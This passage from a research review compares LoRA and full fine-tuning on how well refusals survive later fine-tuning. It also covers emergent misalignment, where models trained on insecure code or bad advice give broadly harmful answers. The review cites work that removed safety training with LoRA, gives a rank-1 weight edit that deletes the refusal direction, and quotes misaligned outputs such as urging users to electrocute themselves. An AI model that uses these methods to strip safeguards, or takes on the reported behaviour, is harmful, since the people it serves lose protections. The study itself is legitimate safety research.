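The three methods did not share the same settings (the step counts follow from the batch sizes):

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
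| Batch size | 20 | 32 | 10 |
| Steps on 100 examples | 25 | about 20 | 50 |
| Steps on 5,000 examples | 1,250 | about 785 | 2,500 |

Before this training, the ASR on HEx-PHI was 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. It was 0% for the versions that had received extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Afterwards, averaged over two seeds, it was:

| Model, extra safety examples | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | ASAM, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 |
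|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 75.4% | 2.4% | 63.3% | 71.2% | 44.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 11.0% | 42.1% | 67.6% | 31.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen, none | 63.6% | 4.5% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 9.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 0.1% | 18.7% | 69.4% | 21.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% | 34.2% |

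After 100 examples, the LoRA versions of the two original chat models were slightly safer than before fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, Llama had lost a large part of its refusals and Qwen only a small part. The ASR rose with more data in all six LoRA rows, so LoRA seems to slow the loss of refusal rather than prevent it.

With 100 examples, ASAM helped Qwen considerably but Llama only a little. With 5,000, it made almost no difference to the two original chat models. Guo and colleagues think both methods work by limiting the sharpening they observed in the last layers.

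### Extra safety training sometimes backfired

After LoRA on 100 examples, the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples had an ASR of 24.5%, ten times that of the model with none, although extra refusal training would be expected to make refusals last longer. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because when Guo and colleagues reported full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples in a separate comparison, the results were within four points of those in the table.

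At 5,000 examples, the 256 extra safety examples made both models worse under LoRA. The 10,000 examples helped Llama but hurt Qwen, whose attack success rate was 16.7% with them and 9.1% without.

The extra safety training used full fine-tuning on refusals written by GPT-4o. One guess is that it partly replaced the effects of the original models' varied safety training with a narrower refusal behavior. That behavior may have been enough to bring ASR to zero but easier to remove. The result does show that an ASR of zero before later fine-tuning is weak evidence of durability.

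### A harsh baseline

Full fine-tuning did more than remove refusals. It also lowered scores on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, where Llama had scored 68.6 and Qwen 74.3 beforehand:

| Method | Llama, 100 | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 55.0 | 28.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| LoRA | 68.2 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| ASAM | 59.6 | 35.9 | 73.3 | 61.9 |

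Llama lost over 13 points in 25 steps of training on everyday instructions. After 5,000 examples, it scored barely above the 25 points expected from guessing. This suggests that a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was too high for full fine-tuning of this model. Anyone adapting it for real use would probably have noticed the damage and lowered the rate.

The table of attack success rates therefore compares LoRA at a moderate setting with full fine-tuning at a destructive one. LoRA may have lost little on MMLU because it protects old abilities, including refusal, or because it changed the model less. Guo and colleagues' tests measure general ability, so they can't show how much each model learned from Alpaca.

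### Low rank or slower change?

The learning rates may help answer this question. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if it is applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and has enough capacity for the data. LoRA's best learning rate is about 10 times that of full fine-tuning, and the ratio may rise to about 15 in runs of under 100 steps or so. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) puts the usual ratio at 10 to 100.

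Guo and colleagues set LoRA's learning rate at only four times the rate for full fine-tuning. But they used an α of 64, while Thinking Machines used 32. Doubling α has the same effect on the first updates as doubling the learning rate, so the ratio was effectively about eight for those updates. If matching full fine-tuning takes the short-run ratio of 15, LoRA's first updates were about half the size they needed to be. If it takes a ratio of ten, they were about four fifths of that size. LoRA also took a fifth fewer steps on 100 examples.

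These figures are rough, because the ratio between the two methods' best learning rates may not be the ratio at which they change a model equally fast. But a factor of two can make a large difference while refusal is collapsing. In Qi and colleagues' run on harmful examples, the ASR was 22.4% after two steps and 76.4% after four. Slower training could therefore explain much of LoRA's advantage at 100 examples, though perhaps not the whole gap between 75.4% and 2.4%.

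LoRA also has something like a built-in warm-up. B starts at zero, so changes in A have almost no effect until B has grown. Thinking Machines point out that this makes the effective learning rate rise during training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on harmless data, a 10-step warm-up preserved most refusals, so LoRA may get some of the same benefit automatically. That benefit would come from starting B at zero, not from the low rank.

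There is a theoretical reason, too, to suspect that LoRA mainly slows the damage. After a small training step on token i, the log-probability of token j changes roughly in proportion to

gᵢ · gⱼ

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two tokens' log-probabilities. Thinking Machines suggest that LoRA resembles full fine-tuning early on because these products are approximately the same for both methods when LoRA covers the layers with most of the weights. Suppose token i comes from an Alpaca answer and token j opens a refusal. By the same reasoning, the two methods should lose about equally much refusal for the same amount of learning from Alpaca. This argument applies only while the weights have moved little, and Adam's rescaling of each weight's step weakens it. It does predict that LoRA's advantage should shrink once the two methods have learned equally much.

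Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for that prediction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with LoRA, and their results closely resemble those of full fine-tuning with tuned settings:

| Test | Full, default settings | Full, tuned settings | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, ASR | 15.96% | 4.62% | 3.72% |
| WildJailbreak, ASR | 57.50% | 48.85% | 44.40% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts, score | 80.48 | 74.76 | 73.33 |

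On AdvBench, LoRA and tuned full fine-tuning differed by about five replies out of 520. Both also made the model less helpful on difficult harmless prompts, by similar amounts. Full fine-tuning with better settings therefore provided most of the protection that seemed to come from LoRA.

Kim and colleagues attribute LoRA's result to a limit on the size of the weight change. But LoRA limits only the rank of that change, and even a rank-1 change can be large. It is therefore safer to say that LoRA changes the model's behaviour more slowly than to say that it changes the weights less.

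### Changing only the rank

If low rank protects refusal, raising the rank should weaken the protection. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch at ranks 16 and 32, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 16. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 then judged replies to the 30% of AdvBench requests that they had set aside for testing. They also tested PiSSA, a variant that starts A and B from the strongest components of the original weight matrix instead of random numbers and zeros. The harmful rates were:

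| Model | Before | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | PiSSA, rank 16 | PiSSA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% | 83.3% | 86.9% |

With ordinary LoRA, doubling the rank made one model less safe and three models safer. When the smaller Llama-2 model was trained on commonsense questions instead, the harmful rate was 7.8% at rank 16, 5.8% at rank 32 and 8.5% at rank 64. Neither dataset shows a consistent effect of rank, but the test can't detect a small one, because with about 156 requests and a rate near 25%, chance can shift a result by three or four points.

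*SPQR* (2025) compared only ranks 4, 8 and 16, and found that safety weakened more at higher ranks. But it tested image generators, whose safety training aims to keep harmful content out of pictures, so the result may not carry over to refusals in text.

In theory, rank should have little effect in short runs for two reasons. First, at a fixed α, the factor α/r keeps early updates about the same size at any rank. Thinking Machines saw early learning curves so similar across ranks that they suspected a bug.

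The other reason is capacity. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B already has about three million trainable parameters. Thinking Machines, drawing on earlier research, estimate that each parameter can store two bits, so the adapter can store about six million. Assuming one bit per token and a generous 700 tokens per answer, 100 Alpaca answers contain about 70,000 bits, and 5,000 contain 3.5 million. So the low rank probably didn't stop Guo and colleagues' models from learning their data at either dataset size. A shortage of capacity therefore isn't a convincing explanation for the refusals that survived, though rank could still affect which directions the weights move in.

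The first reason holds only if α stays fixed. Many people raise α along with the rank, for instance by setting it to r or 2r, which also raises the effective learning rate. A study that does this could find that high ranks weaken refusal when the real cause is faster training.

### Each variant needs its own learning rate

In Li and colleagues' results, PiSSA was less safe than ordinary LoRA in all eight comparisons on Alpaca, with the same rank and learning rate. On the commonsense data, it was less safe in two of three.

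A likely reason appears in work on accuracy, not refusal. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants over a wide range of learning rates. These are some of their scores for a small Gemma model on mathematics, at rank 128 and batch size 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
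| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA looks clearly better at low learning rates and clearly worse at high ones. But when Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, the best scores were within one or two points of each other across the models and tasks they tried.

They attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss. In theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the largest curvature. At the start of training in a small Qwen model, the largest curvature was about ten times as high for PiSSA as for ordinary LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

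At the shared learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, PiSSA was probably training more aggressively than LoRA in Li and colleagues' experiments. It also learned the commonsense tasks better on average at every rank. Because the two methods did different amounts of harm at the same rank, this is the best available hint that refusal depends on how fast a low-rank method changes the model. It is only a hint because PiSSA also starts by changing the strongest directions of each weight matrix, which ordinary LoRA tends to avoid, and lacks LoRA's built-in warm-up, since its B matrix doesn't start at zero.

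### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on LoRA variants. Of these, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Safety comparisons have the same problem, and a method can also look safe because it has learned little.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should first choose a goal for the new task and then set up training to reach it. For LoRA and full fine-tuning, that means tuning the learning rate separately for each method and comparing refusal at the same held-out loss. The data, batch size and learning-rate schedule should be the same. LoRA should cover every layer, because adapters on the attention layers alone learn more slowly and would again look safer only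 because they had learned less.

To isolate the effect of rank, researchers could keep α fixed and compare ranks 1, 8, 64 and 512 with full fine-tuning at equal loss. If refusal fell steadily as rank rose, low rank would be the likely cause of the protection. If all four ranks preserved refusal equally well, and better than full fine-tuning, the cause would more likely be something else about LoRA, such as starting B at zero. If all five runs lost the same amount of refusal, slower learning would explain LoRA's apparent protection.

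Vishnubhotla and colleagues did part of this work, using LoRA but not full fine-tuning. They trained four chat models for five epochs on tasks with checkable answers, then chose the version of each model that was most accurate on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard 3 gave these results on 1,840 unsafe requests:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
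|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 48.1% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| School science, multiple choice | 76.4% | 85.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | 72.0% | 90.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |

The model learned a great deal and stayed about as safe as before. Harmfulness often rose in the first epoch or two and then fell, which is hard to reconcile with damage building up at every step. The experiments used ranks 16 and 64, but the plots of these changes average over both, so they can't show the effect of rank.

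Some of their other results show why a safety score needs checking against the replies themselves. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with four billion weights started answering unsafe requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 often marked these meaningless replies as unsafe, which seems to explain much of the rise in the model's measured harmful rate from 27.0% to 48.7%.

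LoRA doesn't always preserve refusal so well, even on harmless tasks. In *HyperSafe* (2026), average rates of harmful responses rose from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instruction following and commonsense questions. By contrast, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. Differences in tasks, settings and scoring could explain the different results, so none of these figures is a typical effect of LoRA.

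### When the data teach compliance

LoRA offers little protection when the training data contain harmful answers. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, including the 70-billion-parameter version.

Later studies also found that LoRA does little to protect refusal. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found an attack success rate of 94% to 96% after LoRA fine-tuning on data that included 5% harmful questions and answers. *Safe LoRA* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2 on purely harmful data. Full fine-tuning gave a harmfulness score of 4.71 out of 5, only about 0.1 higher than LoRA. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama and Qwen models to classify news articles and online questions, apparently with harmful examples mixed in. The models then refused only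 4% to 20% of AdvBench requests.

This is what one would expect if refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the model's hidden states, as earlier research found. Let u be that direction, as a vector of length 1. To stop a weight matrix W from writing anything along u, one can replace it with

W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

The subtracted part is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1. In principle, rank-1 LoRA could therefore make this change in every matrix it adapts. Training may produce a different solution, but limiting the rank isn't enough to prevent this one.

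## Do training settings decide whether a narrow lesson spreads?

Training settings might affect how widely a trained behaviour spreads, as well as how much refusal a model loses. Hardly anyone has tested whether they affect how widely refusals spread. In the clearest tests, researchers trained models on bad examples with different ranks, learning rates, schedules and training lengths, then asked the models about unrelated subjects.

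### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. An answer might leave a database open to attack without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity.

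The usual test has eight open-ended questions, none about code. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and about 50 or more on coherence. Betley's team found about 20% of GPT-4o's replies misaligned. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team had picked those eight questions for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

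These results apply to safety training only by analogy. Emergent misalignment shows up in answers to harmless questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw no strong effect when they tested misaligned models on harmful requests. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved a chat model along the internal direction linked to refusal. Training on secure code moved it about twice as far as training on insecure code, but only insecure code made it broadly misaligned.

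Developers want the good behaviour taught in safety training to spread. As with bad behaviour, the question is whether a narrow set of examples teaches a narrow habit or a general disposition. If a low LoRA rank made bad lessons spread further, it might also make refusals spread further.

### The sceptical view

Some people who fine-tune models regularly doubt that settings matter much here. They think settings such as LoRA rank affect how fast the training loss falls, and perhaps how well a low training loss carries over to new examples, but hardly change a model's high-level behaviour, which they think the data determine.

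Training settings could plausibly affect whether a narrow lesson spreads, because different optimizers can reach different solutions to the same task, and because what a model learns early in training affects what it learns later, so the order of the data matters. Neither reason shows that rank or learning rate has this effect.

The sceptical view is easier to test in a more exact form. Let L be a model's loss on the narrow task and M its rate of broad misalignment. If settings only determine how much a model learns, then for a given model and dataset

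M = f(L)

with the same function f at every rank and learning rate. If settings change what the model learns, two runs can reach the same L and still differ in M.

### Eighteen ranks

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), by Chris Cundy of the research organization FAR.AI, makes a specific argument against the sceptics. Cundy proposed that LoRA has limited room to build new features for a task such as writing insecure code, so it amplifies a general trait the model already has, a persona that would write such code. Misalignment should then peak at intermediate ranks, because very low ranks should learn too little to have this effect and very high ranks should have room to learn the skill without the persona.

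Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. The loss on held-out code fell steadily as the rank rose. Average misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and fell again at higher ranks, as predicted.

The evidence is weaker than the shape suggests. Only about 2% of replies were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts little or none.

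Two features of the experiment could have produced part of the decline. Models with a lower loss answered in code more often, and the judge tends to score code as incoherent, so those replies were not counted as misaligned. Cundy also had to store the weights at lower precision for ranks above 192.

Even a real peak in misalignment across ranks wouldn't refute the sceptics. The loss fell as the rank rose, so training stopped at a different point in learning the task for each rank. Misalignment might rise and then fall as the loss falls, regardless of rank.

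### Rank 1 is enough

In June 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues showed that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training on risky financial advice. They also got the effect with rank-32 adapters on many more of the model's weight matrices.

These results show that a very low rank doesn't prevent broad misalignment, but they aren't a fair comparison of ranks because other settings also differed. The rank-1 set-up used an α of 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while the rank-32 set-up used an α of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. LoRA ordinarily multiplies the adapter's output by α/r, which is 256 at rank 1 and 2 at rank 32. A rank-1 adapter may need the larger multiplier to learn the task at all.

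Rao and colleagues tested whether the effect is robust. At first, misaligned models seemed to recover after training on 40 examples of safe advice, and then to stay aligned through a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign a realigned model again. The apparent durability of the recovery depended largely on answer length, so a superficial property of the data can matter more than the setting under study.

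### Rank and learning rate together

Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate and LoRA rank in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the share of misaligned replies fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. In the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, the share stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

They then trained ranks 1 and 64 at three learning rates. Here are the six runs in order of their final training loss. The last column leaves out incoherent replies and replies in code:

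| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all replies | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.38% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.75% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.12% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.25% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.62% | 1.7% |

Misalignment in coherent prose rises and then falls as the loss gets lower, so a single hump-shaped curve fits all six runs, as the sceptical view predicts if f has a peak. Drake and Eberstadt predicted that rank 1 would be worse at every learning rate. The prediction failed at the lowest rate, where the rank-1 model learned nothing. They now attribute the results to how far training got rather than to rank alone.

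The question can't be settled from these runs, because every rank-1 run had a higher loss than every rank-64 run. The scaling may partly explain this gap. Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilized LoRA, which multiplies BA by α/√r instead of the ordinary α/r. At a fixed α, the ceiling on the weight change grows with √r, whereas under ordinary scaling it doesn't depend on the rank. If α was the same throughout, the ceiling was eight times as high at rank 64 as at rank 1, so changing the rank also changed the effective learning rate. Betley's recipe, which Cundy followed, uses the same rank-stabilized scaling.

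One result doesn't fit the single curve well. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, rank 32 had four times as much misalignment as rank 64, even though its loss, between 0.133 and 0.144, was no higher. This could be chance, since five seeds at rank 32 gave misalignment rates from 0.12% to 5.50%.

### Full fine-tuning at the same loss

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is stronger evidence against the sceptics. Averaged over four seeds, training on insecure code made 3.41% of replies misaligned with rank-32 LoRA and 0.34% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changed the model's answers less despite making larger internal changes, which is the opposite of what the usual worry about LoRA's learning rate would lead us to expect.

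Their appendix allows a rough comparison at equal loss:

| Method | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all replies | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.75% | 19.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 0.178 | 0.88% | 1.6% |

If M depended only on L, these two runs should have had similar rates. The runs used different training scripts, so their losses aren't strictly comparable. An identical rank-32 recipe ended with a loss about 0.025 higher in the script used for full fine-tuning. After adjusting for this difference, the rank-1 run is closer in loss to a full fine-tuning run that ended at 0.202, in which one of 87 coherent prose replies was misaligned. The gap in misalignment rates is large in both comparisons.

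A second comparison uses the same script for both methods. Rank-32 LoRA ended at a loss of 0.159 to 0.167, with 3.50% of replies misaligned. Full fine-tuning at a very low learning rate ended at 0.159, with 0.75% misaligned. But most of the fully fine-tuned model's replies were in code. Only 196 were in coherent prose, and about 3% of those were misaligned, which makes the difference between the methods less certain.

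Drake and Eberstadt's explanation resembles Cundy's. They estimated a "persona direction" by subtracting the model's average hidden state on aligned replies from its average on misaligned ones. Before fine-tuning, pushing the hidden states along this direction slightly lowered the loss on insecure code, but by the end of full fine-tuning it made almost no difference. A method with little capacity might therefore use the persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning learns the coding habit separately.

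However, the shortcut is only partly specific to bad code, since the slope of the loss along the direction was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code. The measured shift relative to the persona also depends on the text used. On the original texts, LoRA moved the chat model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved it away. On an independent set of answers, both moved it away, and full fine-tuning moved it further.

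The measurements taken during training are more convincing. If full fine-tuning followed LoRA's hump-shaped curve, misalignment should have risen partway through the run and then fallen. But at all eight points measured, no more than 0.75% of replies were misaligned, even at step 11, when most replies were still in prose. Adding a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values didn't produce much misalignment either, so the larger weight changes in full fine-tuning probably don't explain the difference from LoRA.

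This is good evidence that the training method can change what a model learns from insecure code, at least in this model. Full fine-tuning still isn't safe in general. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on bad medical advice, 25.1% of replies were misaligned with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. The choice of method seems to matter much less when the examples are openly harmful.

### Does longer training spread the lesson further?

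Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. They used rank-32 LoRA for the open models, which had 4 to 671 billion weights. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed emergent misalignment with both seeds.

The researchers also saved the open models during training and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. When misalignment appeared, it usually came late. At the last checkpoint with no significant difference in misalignment between the copies, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. One DeepSeek run reached that level at step 8 of 40. Stopping early avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill in five of the seven affected runs.

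OpenAI's service didn't provide intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap between its alignment score and the secure-code model's shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a 10-point scale.

Both results are useful to anyone fine-tuning a model, but neither refutes the sceptical view. A model's skill score can level off while its loss keeps falling, because training can keep making the wanted answers more probable after the model already writes them most of the time. Two models with the same skill score can therefore have different losses, and the safer models may have learned less from the data in ways the coding test didn't detect.

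Misalignment that appears late in training also seems to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that the LoRA runs with the lowest loss were among the least misaligned. Both findings could hold if misalignment rises and then falls as training continues, and Schreiber and Goldstein's runs ended before the peak. This is a guess, and the peak may not exist in larger models.

When models were trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned only 38.6% of the task on average. Early stopping could never avoid the misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. Some of this is unsurprising, since questions about harm and safety are close to what the models learned from the medical data.

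Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to separate the narrow lesson from the broad one in *BLOCK-EM*. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into more interpretable features, to find a few features that could turn misalignment on and off. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for strengthening those features. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

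λ × max(0, z − z_base)²

where z is the feature's strength in the current model, z_base is its strength in the original model and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Nothing happens unless the feature becomes stronger than it was. For features that training weakens as misalignment grows, the penalty works in the opposite direction.

At one strong setting, the method cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data, and the models still performed their narrow tasks almost as well. So a model can learn a narrow harmful behaviour without most of the spread. But misalignment returned when training went on long enough. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had started to produce it through other features or layers. The longer training seems to have changed how the model produced the behaviour internally, while the data still determined the behaviour's general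 direction.

### Looking for a narrower solution

Ordinary training may miss a narrow solution because general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one subject, as Anna Soligo and colleagues, who worked with Turner, concluded in 2026. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) write that this conclusion rests on measures of efficiency and stability. That is, the general solution fits the data more easily and is harder to disturb.

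Zhang and colleagues then looked for learning-rate schedules that would lead to a different solution. Large swings in the learning rate might push a model from one solution to another. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, at peak rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. Some schedules lowered the rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts and with warm-ups of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others raised and lowered it in cycles.

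Their measure comes close to a test of M = f(L). They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, then reported the largest gap in alignment score. That gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 questions, but shrank to between about 1.5 and 4 points with 200 or more. Noise inflates the measure because it picks the largest gap among many pairs, so the small final values are fairly strong evidence that the schedules made little difference.

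Training loss predicted alignment much better. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84, so models that fitted the bad advice better were usually less aligned. This is the best support for the sceptical view, but it covers one model, one dataset and only LoRA. The schedules also produced similar loss curves, so the runs may all have reached the same solution. In addition, the bad financial advice is openly harmful, and Drake and Eberstadt found that with this kind of data even the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered little.

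### A lower limit on spillover

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a model can't learn a few examples without changing its outputs on other inputs. This is easiest to see in a model whose outputs change linearly with its weights.

Let e be the list of errors that fine-tuning has to remove, Δ the change in the weights, and J the matrix of how strongly each output on the training examples depends on each weight. Removing the errors requires

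JΔ = e

If σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter those outputs, then Δ must have a length of at least ‖e‖/σ. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that affect the training examples. Let γ² be the smallest average squared change in other outputs that a step of length 1 in any of those directions causes. It follows that

average squared change elsewhere ≥ γ²‖Δ‖² ≥ (γ‖e‖/σ)²

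For instance, with one training example and γ equal to half of σ, the average squared change elsewhere is at least a quarter of the squared error removed. Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar bound for nonlinear models, as long as the weights stay close to their starting values.

Neither the learning rate nor the number of steps appears in the bound, so a lower rate or an earlier stop can reduce the minimum spillover only by leaving part of the error uncorrected. Once two runs have fitted the same examples, the same minimum applies to both, which is close to the sceptical view. The bound also explains why small weight changes don't guarantee a narrow effect. LoRA could change the minimum, however, because it restricts the available directions and so may change γ and σ.

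The lower bound is of little use for estimating the size of emergent misalignment. It assumes squared error, plain gradient descent and few examples, and it gets weaker as the dataset grows; Betley's dataset has 6,000 examples. It also counts any change in output, harmful or not. Because it sets only a minimum, two runs with the same bound could have very different amounts of spillover.

### Data and measurement

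The training data matter more than rank. With full fine-tuning and the same general recipe, Drake and Eberstadt found average misalignment of 0.1% after training on insecure code, 6.4% after reckless sports advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 21.7% after bad medical advice. The sports advice was rated the most harmful, so the order doesn't follow how openly harmful the examples are.

How far a narrow lesson spreads also depends on the task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built datasets from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to new subjects with the same task than to new tasks on the same subject. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine would be more likely to tutor badly in finance than to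 write harmful medical summaries. If refusals spread similarly, covering more tasks in safety training might help more than covering more subjects, but nobody has shown this.

A single misalignment rate may also hide differences between settings. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets, using 3,202 prompts to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ widely in their rates of each kind. The researchers used one training configuration throughout, so these differences came from the models and data. But two LoRA ranks could also produce the same overall rate and different behaviour, and most of the experiments on settings would not detect the difference.

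### How much is learned, or what?

The evidence on rank, learning rate and schedule within LoRA favours the sceptics. These settings can change the amount of misalignment a great deal, but differences in training loss could explain most of these changes. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning is the most likely exception, though the evidence for it so far comes mainly from one dataset and one family of models.

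Comparing LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning at equal loss, as suggested earlier for refusal, would distinguish between the two possibilities. Researchers could try several learning rates for each method, save checkpoints often, and plot broad misalignment against held-out loss on the narrow task. If all the runs fell on one curve, the settings would only determine how far along it a model gets. If the runs fell on separate curves, the settings would be changing what the model learns.

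The runs need overlapping losses, which Drake and Eberstadt's runs at ranks 1 and 64 didn't have. They also need the same script and scaling, and enough seeds to give a reliable result despite a spread like the one at rank 32. Each run should have a control trained on good answers to the same prompts. Researchers should report how many replies are in code, and score several kinds of behaviour on a few hundred questions rather than eight.

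The same design would work for safety training, with refusals in place of bad examples. Researchers could teach a base model to refuse requests about weapons, match the runs by their loss on new weapons requests, and measure how often the models refuse requests about fraud or requests in other languages. They would also need to test harmless requests, to rule out a general rise in refusal.

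## Can refusal be made to survive later fine-tuning?

A low learning rate in later fine-tuning preserves more refusals, but the developer who did the safety training often doesn't control that rate. Researchers have therefore tried to change safety training so that its effects last, or to repair the model after later fine-tuning. Several of their methods do well in the researchers' own tests, but most of those tests cover a narrow range of training settings.

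### Deeper refusal helps against harmless data

Teaching a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer also makes its refusals last longer, at least when the later data is harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Llama-2 model on the same datasets as the original chat model, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. They ran each experiment with and without a 10-step warm-up. The ASR on HEx-PHI was:

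| Later fine-tuning | Original | Recovery-trained | Original, warm-up | Recovery-trained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| SQL | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
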